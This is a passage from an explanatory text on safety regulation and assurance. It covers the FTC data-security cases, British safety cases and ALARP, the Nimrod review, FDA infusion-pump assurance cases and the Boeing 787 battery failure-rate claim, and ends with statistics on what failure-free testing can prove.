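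The case of MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, shows how hard such a rule can be to enforce. The department fined the hospital $4.3 million after a laptop was stolen and two USB drives went missing, all holding unencrypted patient data. A federal appeals court cancelled the fine in 2021 because the rule required "a mechanism" for encryption and the hospital had one, even though staff had not used it on those devices. The department had also failed to explain why it had not fined other organisations after similar losses. In January 2025 the department proposed making nearly all the addressable safeguards mandatory, partly because some organisations were treating them as optional.

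For most other businesses, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an even more general law that bans "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Since the mid-2000s, the FTC has applied this ban to poor data security, one firm at a time, and almost every firm has settled.

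The hotel group Wyndham challenged the FTC in court. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC alleged that they took card details from more than 619,000 customers. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card data as readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that the FTC had no authority over data security and had never said what the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled to know only that a court might find its conduct unfair after weighing the costs and benefits, and that this possibility should have been clear after the second break-in. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable, and the parties settled a few months later.

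LabMD, a small medical laboratory, won its case at a later stage. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with data on 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair but struck down the order for holding the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges imagined a later hearing on whether LabMD had obeyed. An FTC expert would say the programme lacked a necessary measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would give the judge no way to choose between them.

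The two rulings are compatible. Under *Wyndham*, a firm can be found to have broken the law for failing a general duty of reasonable care, but under *LabMD*, an order backed by penalties must specify what the firm has to do. Pollution permits meet that requirement because the official decides once what is reasonable and writes it into the permit as a numeric limit.

### Making judgement more predictable

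The main advantage of case-by-case judgement is speed. EPA proposed limits for Merrimack's scrubber water in 2011, four years before it issued national limits. The FTC acted on data breaches without waiting for a new law. The disadvantages are that firms get little notice, similar cases end differently, and courts may reject vague decisions. A regulator can reduce each of these problems.

Firms get more notice when the regulator publishes what it has decided before. In *Start with Security* (2015), the FTC drew ten lessons from more than 50 of its cases. These cases are limited as guidance because a complaint describes what the FTC considers inadequate but not what would be enough, and no court has tested most of the allegations. In *Wyndham*, the judges found the complaints useful to a firm trying to understand the law, but agreed with the company that the settlement orders were of little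 use. Early contact also helps, and EPA (2025) advises permit writers to approach firms before a permit is due for renewal and ask for measurements from before and after treatment, along with any pilot tests.

Model decisions can make outcomes more consistent. EPA, for example, points permit writers to at least 65 existing permits with PFAS limits. A state can also make one judgment for many sites, as California did in its general permit for industrial stormwater. Trihydro's *California Stormwater Workshop Handouts* reproduces that permit, in which most technology-based limits rest on best professional judgment. A copied limit carries over any mistake in the original, much as a medical device can inherit the weaknesses of its predicate. The permit writer should therefore check the data behind the original limit.

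Published reasons let others find such mistakes. EPA requires a fact sheet that gives a "transparent, reproducible, and defensible description" of how the permit writer reached each limit. The Chemours fact sheet only partly meets this requirement. It includes the calculations for the draft, so outsiders could see where the 640 came from. But the entry for how best professional judgment produced any limits is "N/A", even though the last pages attribute the temporary limits to best professional judgment. When critics of an earlier Chemours permit said that limits must reflect what the technology can achieve, North Carolina DEQ cited its "professional judgement and experience", which nobody outside the department can check.

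A regulator can satisfy a court that wants specifics by keeping "reasonable" as the test for its own decision and putting concrete duties in the order that follows. The FTC moved in this direction after *LabMD*, announcing in January 2020 that its new orders named particular safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and encryption, and required a senior manager to certify compliance every year. However, specific duties go out of date, as Merrimack's did within three years. Discharge permits last at most five years before an official has to review them, while FTC data-security orders commonly last twenty.

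## Reading a safety case and finding its weak points

In Britain's most hazardous industries, the legal standard is also what is reasonable in the circumstances, but the firm has to set out its whole argument for the regulator in a safety case. British regulators have worked with safety cases for about sixty years, and public inquiries have recorded in detail how some of these cases went wrong.

### From reactors to oil platforms

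Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). An Act passed that year still governs nuclear site licences. The Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in its *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* that most licence conditions set goals and let the firm decide how to meet them. One condition requires the firm to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

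The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Light liquid fuel leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst gas pipelines linking the platform to others, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the operator had not assessed its major hazards systematically and that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. The rules of the time mostly prescribed equipment and procedures, so an operator could comply without working out how a fire might spread. Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case, and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) replace the energy department as the safety regulator, because the department also promoted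 oil production. Regulations in 1992 put this into law.

An offshore operator may not start work until HSE accepts its safety case. According to HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in March 2006, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken measures to control them. It must also show that its management system is adequate, including for contractors, and that it has arranged proper audits.

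### ALARP as the acceptance test

The operator must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but doesn't have to eliminate it. The Court of Appeal explained this standard in a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

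Inspectors usually compare the firm's precautions with recognised good practice. A firm that departs from it must show that its measures work at least as well. If a new technology has no recognised good practice, the firm should follow whatever existing practice is relevant and consider what more it could do. HSE presumes that the firm will adopt each further measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

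Some risks are too high for this weighing. HSE divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, acceptable if reduced to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. Offshore operators have typically set the limit above which a risk is unacceptable at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per worker per year.

In the middle region, a firm may support its decision with a calculation. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views, puts the rule as a formula. A firm may reject a measure if

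cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

Suppose an operator estimates that its platform has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. The platform has 20 years left to run, and a blast wall costing £300,000 would prevent 80% of the expected deaths. The number of deaths avoided is

1/10,000 × 50 × 20 × 0.8 = 0.08.

HSE's 2006 principles value a life at £1 million, so the wall's benefit is £80,000. The wall costs 3.75 times as much and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But HSE considers that an offshore operator can reject a safety measure only if it costs at least six times its benefit, partly because one accident can kill many people. The operator must therefore build the wall.

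If the operator had put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 20,000, the benefit would have been £40,000 and the ratio 7.5, and the operator could have left the wall out. Few firms have data good enough to tell those two probabilities apart. HSE therefore expects firms to test how much the result depends on their assumptions, especially when they use it to reject a measure, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. The factor is also open to dispute. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from 3 for workers and from 2 to 10 for the public, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as "gross".

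### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, a guide that the nuclear regulator ONR reissued for its inspectors in June 2026, calls for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. For example, a firm might claim that reactor fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults, and support this with test results, calculations and operating records. Writers often leave out the argument because they think the connection between claim and evidence is obvious.

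A simpler example is an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient at a set rate. The manufacturer's top claim might be that the pump will not give a hospital patient a dangerous overdose. To support that claim, the manufacturer might argue that an overdose can happen in three ways and that it has controlled each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
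| Fluid cannot run freely into the patient | Bench tests of the valve | Hospitals use the tubing that the firm tested | Valves crack after months of use |
| The pump keeps to the set rate | Flow measurements on 60 new pumps | Pumps stay calibrated | Older pumps drift |
| Nurses notice a wrong setting | A trial with 30 nurses | Wards are like the test room | Nurses learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often |

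Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in the argument. A defeater may show that the sub-claim is false, as a report of a free-flowing pump would. It may show that the evidence is wrong, perhaps because someone miscalibrated the flow meter. It may also show that the evidence is accurate but fails to support the sub-claim. For example, measurements on 60 new pumps are weak evidence about pumps that have been on a ward for five years.

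The assessor should also check the step from the three sub-claims to the top claim. All three could be true and the top claim still false if an overdose could happen in a fourth way, such as a pharmacy supplying the drug at ten times the strength on the label. Nothing in the table would show this, but an assessor can look for missing hazards by listing the ways the product could cause harm before reading the firm's list.

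Many firms draw the argument as a diagram. The best-known method is Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers at the University of York developed. It shows claims as boxes, with arrows leading down to the strategy for proving each claim and then to the evidence. Assumptions appear at the side. A gap in the reasoning is easier to spot in a diagram than in 300 pages of text. ONR nevertheless tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation and to concentrate on whether the firm has demonstrated safety by logical argument and evidence.

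### What British assessors look for

An assessor needs to know whether the firm has described the real installation. ONR warns of cases that differ from the plant as built, or that leave out ageing or the combined effect of many small modifications. Often the people who wrote them didn't know the plant well or hadn't consulted its operators. An assessor can find such errors by visiting the site, but usually not by rereading the document.

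HSE expects the firm to search for hazards systematically and to consider combinations of failures, such as a gas leak followed by a failure to shut off the leaking section. The firm must also ask whether its emergency equipment would survive the accident. Piper Alpha's first explosion disabled the control room, where staff would have directed the response.

Firms can make a large risk look small by dividing it into smaller ones. If a platform has 200 joints that could leak, the risk from each may seem too slight to analyse, although the total is serious. HSE therefore asks firms to explain how they decided which risks to set aside. It also looks separately at people who face much more danger than the average worker, because an average can hide their higher risk.

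The type of safeguard matters too. HSE prefers firms to remove a hazard altogether, then to prevent accidents, and only after that to rely on detecting, controlling and limiting them. An operator that depends on written procedures where it could have redesigned the equipment has a weak case, even if the procedures are good. When a safeguard depends on people, the firm should show that they can do the task in an emergency. ONR also warns against using probabilities to make up for poor engineering.

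ONR expects firms to be open about weaknesses and uncertainties. It regards a "good news culture", unchallenged expert judgement and easy repairs postponed with no set date as symptoms of a poor case. Since June 2026 it has also expected firms to disclose where they used artificial intelligence to draft text, compile arguments or carry out analysis.

Under HSE's *Framework diagram safety case assessment*, specialist assessors must keep to their assigned scope and need not reassess information that HSE has already accepted. This saves time, but a mistake that passes one review may survive later ones, much as a flawed clearance for one medical device can affect the clearance of later devices.

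### The FDA tries safety cases on infusion pumps

In April 2010 the FDA proposed that makers of infusion pumps include a safety case in their 510(k) notices. Pumps had been failing in many ways, including software errors, flat batteries, alarms that didn't sound and confusing controls. Some manufacturers had reported the cause of a problem as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these problems to design faults that the manufacturers could have corrected.

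The legal test was still equivalence to a predicate. In *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), FDA justified the new paperwork by reasoning that without a systematic comparison its reviewers would probably overlook information that could affect their decision. Firms also tended to analyse only the part of a pump they had changed, whereas a safety case covers the whole pump and can show how a change in one part affects the others.

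In its final guidance, issued in December 2014, the FDA recommends that each safety case cover four broad hazards: errors in delivery, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as burns or electric shock. The firm should trace every hazardous situation it finds to at least one safeguard and show that it has tested the safeguard in the finished design. The FDA also asks for a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, which addresses the missing fourth cause in the example above. Its reviewers then compare the firm's arguments with reports of problems from pumps already in use.

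An FDA branch chief said that early assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). The FDA then ran a pilot with 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. The agency's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer its questions, but it cleared more pumps and firms withdrew fewer notices. The FDA's review time did not change significantly.

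These results concern the review process and do not show whether the pumps harmed fewer patients. The FDA did see better results when it inspected manufacturers, but it had begun inspecting all 20 registered firms in November 2011, and the inspections themselves may have prompted the improvement.

Firms found safety cases time-consuming to prepare. The FDA first estimated that a case would take 56 hours, one for each of 56 hazards, and later doubled that to 112. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014) records two objections that the estimate was too low. One commenter informally surveyed manufacturers and found an average of 12.83 months of one person's work, with a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, the average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's revised figure. The other commenter estimated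 560 hours for an experienced team. The FDA kept its revised figure. It objected that the survey didn't define a working month, and that much of the work in the 560 hours, such as gathering design data, was something firms already had to do.

That reply is partly fair. If a firm has already analysed its hazards properly, writing the case mostly means organising what it knows. A firm that needs three years may be doing the analysis for the first time, and if so, the time it takes is a sign that the request was useful.

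### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that carried air at about 400 degrees. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The Nimrod exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Eighteen months earlier, BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. It worked with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

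The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traced the danger to design changes in the 1960s that put hot pipes close to where fuel could leak. The aircraft had a history of leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard them as normal. The safety case was the best opportunity to notice the combination of fuel and heat, but its authors missed it.

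BAE Systems had left much of the work undone, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those that nobody had properly dealt with. An assessor could have seen that something was wrong by counting the unfinished entries, even without understanding fuel systems.

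*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how BAE Systems handed over the document during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon, and the ministry signed it off there. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had taken no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read BAE Systems' reports.

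The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts Haddon-Cave's reply that Piper Alpha, judged only by past incidents, could also have been considered safe the day before it exploded.

### Signs of a paper exercise

Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways at an inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. A senior railway inspector testified that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

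Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults that were common in military safety cases, and recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a York safety engineer, on seven traps to avoid. ONR reproduces both lists for its inspectors and adds symptoms from its own experience. Several of the signs are easy to check:

- The firm set out to show that the product is safe, and hardly considered how it might fail.
- The people who operate or maintain the product have never seen the case. On the Nimrod, the whole document was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.
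- Outside consultants wrote it without visiting the installation.
- Minor hazards get as much space as catastrophic ones. Haddon-Cave suspected that some authors added pages to justify their invoices.
- A diagram has a box stating that the firm has dealt with all identified hazards, but the hazard log has open entries.
- The ALARP argument comes at the end and defends decisions that the firm had already made.
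- The description matches the original design of an old product, and leaves out wear and later modifications.
- Nobody has updated the case since the regulator accepted it.
- Auditors confirmed that the firm followed its procedure for writing the case, but did not ask whether the argument was sound.

Length and poor writing are less serious faults, since a nuclear plant needs a long safety case and a good engineer may write badly. The open entries in the hazard log and the absence of operators deserve the most attention, because they suggest that the firm does not know how safe its product is. It is also a mistake to trust a case because it looks professional. Haddon-Cave warned of "a false comfort in complexity" after seeing diagrams several yards long.

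### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases more fundamentally. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identified, and notes that these problems echo Haddon-Cave's findings. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. On this view, even a firm that does everything properly is at risk of this bias, because it has asked its engineers to prove that the product is safe.

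Two honest and competent engineers could, for example, test the infusion pump differently. One who wants to support the claim about free flow might test the valve, find that it holds, and move on. The other, told to find a way to overdose a patient, might hang the pump well above the bed, fit the wrong tubing, or damage the valve before testing it.

Hobbs, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Leveson has suggested that a regulator may adopt the firm's way of thinking by reading its argument, when it should act as an adversary.

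Other engineers disagree. Peter Ladkin asked in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014) why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. Another contributor, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases, and noted that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. These are the impressions of experienced people, but people are poor at noticing their own bias. The comparison with aviation suggests that safety cases may be no more prone to bias than other methods, but it doesn't show that their assessors are unbiased.

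A related complaint is that writing takes time away from engineering. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so, citing the Nimrod as its example. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, and did not conclude that regulators should abandon them.

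### How little anyone has measured

No one has shown that safety cases reduce accidents, which makes this argument harder to settle. HSE's head of offshore safety wrote in 2006 that incidents had fallen and that the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. That is plausible, but it comes from the official in charge of the regime. Every British platform needed a safety case, so there was no comparison group, and Piper Alpha had given operators other reasons to improve.

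In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accepted that confirmation bias is a credible concern and that many people doubt whether safety cases are worth their cost. They pointed out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are worth their cost either. The lack of evidence for safety cases is therefore no reason to prefer an untested alternative.

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of these methods usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. An assessor who receives a case with "95% confidence" attached should ask where the figure came from.

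There also seem to be no experiments on whether reviewers catch flawed arguments. A regulator could run one fairly cheaply by planting errors in a realistic safety case, giving it to several assessors, and counting how many errors each finds. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much assurance a regulator's acceptance adds beyond the firm's own belief that its product is safe.

### Making the firm argue against itself

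Engineers have proposed several remedies for the bias, including changing what a safety case sets out to show. Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, advised firms to argue that they have controlled the risks, not that the system is safe, and to point out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave went further and recommended renaming the documents "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have had little effect on a firm that wanted approval.

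A stronger remedy is to require the firm to search for counter-evidence. For each step, the firm records what would defeat that step, how it looked for such evidence, and what it found. The assessor can then judge how thorough the search was as well as its result. In the pump example, "we found no cracked valves" is much stronger evidence if the firm examined 200 valves after a year on hospital wards than if it waited for complaints. The FDA's use of problem reports is better still, because the firm doesn't choose which reports the FDA sees.

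Independent challenge addresses the bias more directly, since the challenger has no wish to see the argument succeed. Kelly observed that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that firms often lack the skills to criticise. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, who made no difference. An assessor should therefore ask to see the challenger's objections and what the firm changed in response. If the challenger raised no objections, they may not have examined the case closely.

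Firms can also state their doubts, as ONR expects them to. But a firm may admit small weaknesses and leave out large ones. Operators and maintenance staff can help the assessor check for this, because they know what goes wrong from day to day. If the firm's list leaves out problems that worry them, the assessor can start with those.

Timing affects all of these remedies. A firm that writes its safety case while designing the product can act on what it finds, and the FDA notes that this may also cost less than correcting a finished design. Once the design is final, a firm that finds a new hazard must either make an expensive change or excuse the flaw. Kelly called a case built on such excuses an "apologetic safety case", in which the firm admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and explains why this is acceptable. Habli and colleagues reject criticism that assumes firms always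 write the case at the end. Work on the Nimrod safety case, however, began more than 30 years after the design work, when the ministry was already flying the aircraft and had little wish to hear that it was dangerous.

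## Testing the numbers in a safety claim

Safety cases often include a probability, and a small change in it can decide whether a firm has to act, as with the blast wall on the oil platform. An assessor needs to know where the number came from and how much evidence is needed to support it. The Boeing 787's battery is a useful example because events contradicted Boeing's number about 16 months after the first delivery, and American and Japanese investigators then worked out how Boeing had reached it.

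### Nine special conditions for a new battery

In September 2004 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The FAA's battery rules did not adequately cover the ways in which these batteries fail. When existing rules don't fit a new design feature, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that aircraft, which should make it as safe as the ordinary rules would. It issued nine for the 787 in 2007. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by America's transport accident investigators, reproduces them in full. In brief:

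1. Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures while charging and discharging, and during all but very unlikely failures of the charger or monitoring system.
2. The design must rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.
3. Explosive or toxic gases must not build up in hazardous quantities.
4. The installation must meet the existing fire rules for flammable fluids.
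5. Escaping corrosive fluids or gases must not seriously damage nearby structures or equipment.
6. Heat from a short circuit must not endanger the structure or essential systems.
7. The charging system must prevent overcharging and disconnect a battery that overheats or fails.
8. The crew must get a warning if a battery needed for safe operation runs low.
9. Maintenance instructions must cover capacity checks and the storage of spares.

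The conditions specify results and mostly leave the manufacturer to prove them. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) reports that they were identical to those for the emergency-light batteries on the Airbus A380, although the 787's batteries had a different layout and capacity. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) notes that FAA staff relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to decide which tests would show compliance. The staff approved Boeing's test plan in January 2007, eight months before the conditions were final.

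### The claim and the record

Boeing's main concern was venting, in which an overheated cell releases hot gas and flammable liquid. It required venting with fire to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and venting with smoke alone less than once in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it added protection against overcharging. It estimated that cells would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, almost exactly the limit for smoke alone.

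On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after the passengers had left. Nine days later a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight. The pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. The world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours in total. Boeing's rate predicts

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052 events

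in that time. If events occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. Each 787 carries two of these batteries. If Boeing's figure applied to each battery separately, the chance would be about 1 in 19,000, which does little to rescue the claim. The two failures may also have had a common cause, such as cold weather, in which case they were not independent. But then Boeing's estimate had left out that cause.

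A minimum for the true rate is the lowest rate that gives two or more events at least a 5% chance of occurring in 52,000 hours. That rate is about one event in 146,000 hours, 68 times what Boeing claimed. The Japan Transport Safety Board instead divided two events by about 50,000 hours and got a rate 400 times the claim.

### Where the number came from

The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese firm that made the battery as a subcontractor to the French company Thales. The 787 cell was new and had no service record, so GS Yuasa based the estimate on about 14,000 of its industrial cells, which had a similar structure. It had received no reports of failures among them, so it entered zero failures in a Poisson calculation. It then adjusted the result for cell size.

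The Japan Transport Safety Board criticised GS Yuasa for using a confidence level of 60%, where statisticians commonly use 95%. With no failures in T hours, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.92/T at 60% confidence and 3.0/T at 95%. Using 60% therefore made the limit about three times lower, but the claim was wrong by much more than that.

The main weakness was that the operating hours came from a different use, not that there were too few cells. If 14,000 cells run continuously for a year, they accumulate about 123 million hours. But the NTSB found no documented comparison between the demands on a cell in a factory and those on a cell in an airliner, where changes in altitude add stress. The two types of cell also differed somewhat in chemistry. No failures were reported, but customers may not report every failure.

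The 787 battery had failures of its own during development. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire while charging at another supplier, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system, most likely because of an internal short circuit. The suppliers redesigned the battery after each event, so neither is direct evidence against the final version. But Boeing's safety assessment, dated two months after the second event, still relied on the clean record of the industrial cells.

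### A test that did not match the aircraft

Boeing knew that an internal short circuit could send a cell into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. Its claim that only overcharging could cause a fire depended on its assumption that the runaway would not spread to the other seven cells.

The main evidence was one test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell of a preproduction battery. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The battery lacked the ground wire it would have on the aircraft and was well below its maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. Boeing and its suppliers told investigators about other nail tests of whole batteries but had no records of them. The FAA accepted the result, and the certification plan didn't require a test of internal short circuits.

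After the two failures, the American and Japanese investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions.

| Test | Ground wire | Starting temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Similar to the battery bay in flight | No |
| Japan | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japan | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| NTSB | Yes | 11–14 °C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70 °C | Yes, to all cells |

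The Japan Transport Safety Board thought the missing ground wire very likely explained the reassuring result in 2006. With the wire in place, a swollen cell that touched the metal frame could send a large current through the wire, and the resulting electric arcs heated the other cells. But the missing wire can't be the whole explanation, because in the NTSB's two tests the runaway spread in a hot battery without the wire and did not spread in a cool battery with one. With only one trial for each set of conditions, some of the difference may also be due to chance. These results are a reason not to rely on a single test under mild conditions.

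Thales reviewed GS Yuasa's work, and Boeing reviewed the work of both. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers then examined the safety assessment. None of them caught the error, partly because the assessment never stated the assumption. The certification documents did not connect that assumption to special condition 2, which ruled out thermal runaway. Outside experts might have noticed the error, because researchers on a US government car programme had found by 2000 that a short circuit in one cell could spread to others.

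### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded American 787s on 16 January 2013 and let them return in April, after Boeing had added insulation between the battery's cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. The NTSB never found out what had started the short circuit, so the new design had to work even if cells kept failing. In January 2014 a cell vented on a parked 787 at Narita, near Tokyo. The other seven cells were still producing a normal voltage, and the enclosure kept the liquid out of the aircraft. This was a realistic test, but one incident can't show how often the enclosure will work.

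In May 2014 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers test a battery by forcing a cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the conditions most likely to produce a severe result. It also wanted independent experts to advise the FAA early in the certification of new technology. In November it recommended that firms identify and justify the key assumptions in their safety assessments, and link each special condition to the evidence for it. Where a firm could not fully justify an important assumption, the NTSB wanted a more cautious analysis or design. Japan's investigators asked the FAA to review the estimated failure rate.

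Revising the technical standard took longer. An industry standard for lithium batteries, DO-311, had existed since 2008, and Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa had sat on the committee that wrote it. It had no procedure for simulating an internal short circuit, so applying it to the 787 might not have revealed the problem. According to the FAA, a committee submitted a revision in June 2015, but the body that approves such standards rejected it over its format, its battery categories and missing design requirements. *Lithium Battery Systems for Aerospace Applications* (Pereira, 2023) dates the approval of the revised standard to December 2017 and its adoption in an FAA technical order to March 2018, five years after the fire in Boston.

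In *Guidance on Testing and Installation of Rechargeable Lithium Battery and Battery Systems* (2015), the FAA acknowledged that the ordinary rules still did not cover lithium batteries adequately. It was still issuing special conditions in 2026, such as those for a backup display battery on a small Airbus transport aircraft, but the wording has changed. Nine conditions that took effect in March 2026 for the emergency lights on some Textron jets include preventing "thermal propagation", according to PolicyRisk's *Textron Jets Toughen Up Lithium Battery Safeguards*.

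### The rule of three

An assessor can check how much a clean record proves with a short calculation. Suppose a product goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failing in each trial is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

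p ≈ 3/n.

If a manufacturer tests 60 infusion pumps and finds no faults, for example, up to 5% of its pumps could still be faulty.

The rule also applies to hours of use. To support a rate of one in 10 million hours, Boeing would have needed about 30 million failure-free hours. A hundred batteries running day and night would take 34 years to reach that total. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

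Refuting a low failure rate takes far less evidence than supporting one. Two failures in 52,000 hours were enough to discredit Boeing's figure, but 52,000 hours with no failures would have supported a rate no lower than about one failure in 17,000 hours.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that someone would notice a failure. Running the same test 100 times on one battery does not count as 100 trials of the design. GS Yuasa had plenty of hours of data, but the formula doesn't measure whether those hours were relevant.

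### What testing cannot show

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets this limit would take three billion failure-free hours, or 34 years of running 10,000 copies continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

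They also considered a common way around the problem, building two versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. But checking that the failures are independent at that level takes as much testing as checking the combined failure rate directly. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson also reported an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

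Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should believe about a system after watching it run for t hours without a failure. If that person began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

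t ÷ (t + s).

On test evidence alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. After 52,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving another 10 million is about 0.5%. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test.

A safety claim can legitimately rely on a simple design, mathematical proof, measured failure rates for the components, and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that combining such evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one in a billion for complex software. Physical parts are somewhat easier to assess, because engineers can speed up wear with heat and vibration. They can then combine the rates of known failures in a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures lead to a large one. The result depends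 on how complete the list of failures is, and the 787's fault tree left out thermal runaway spreading from one battery cell to another.

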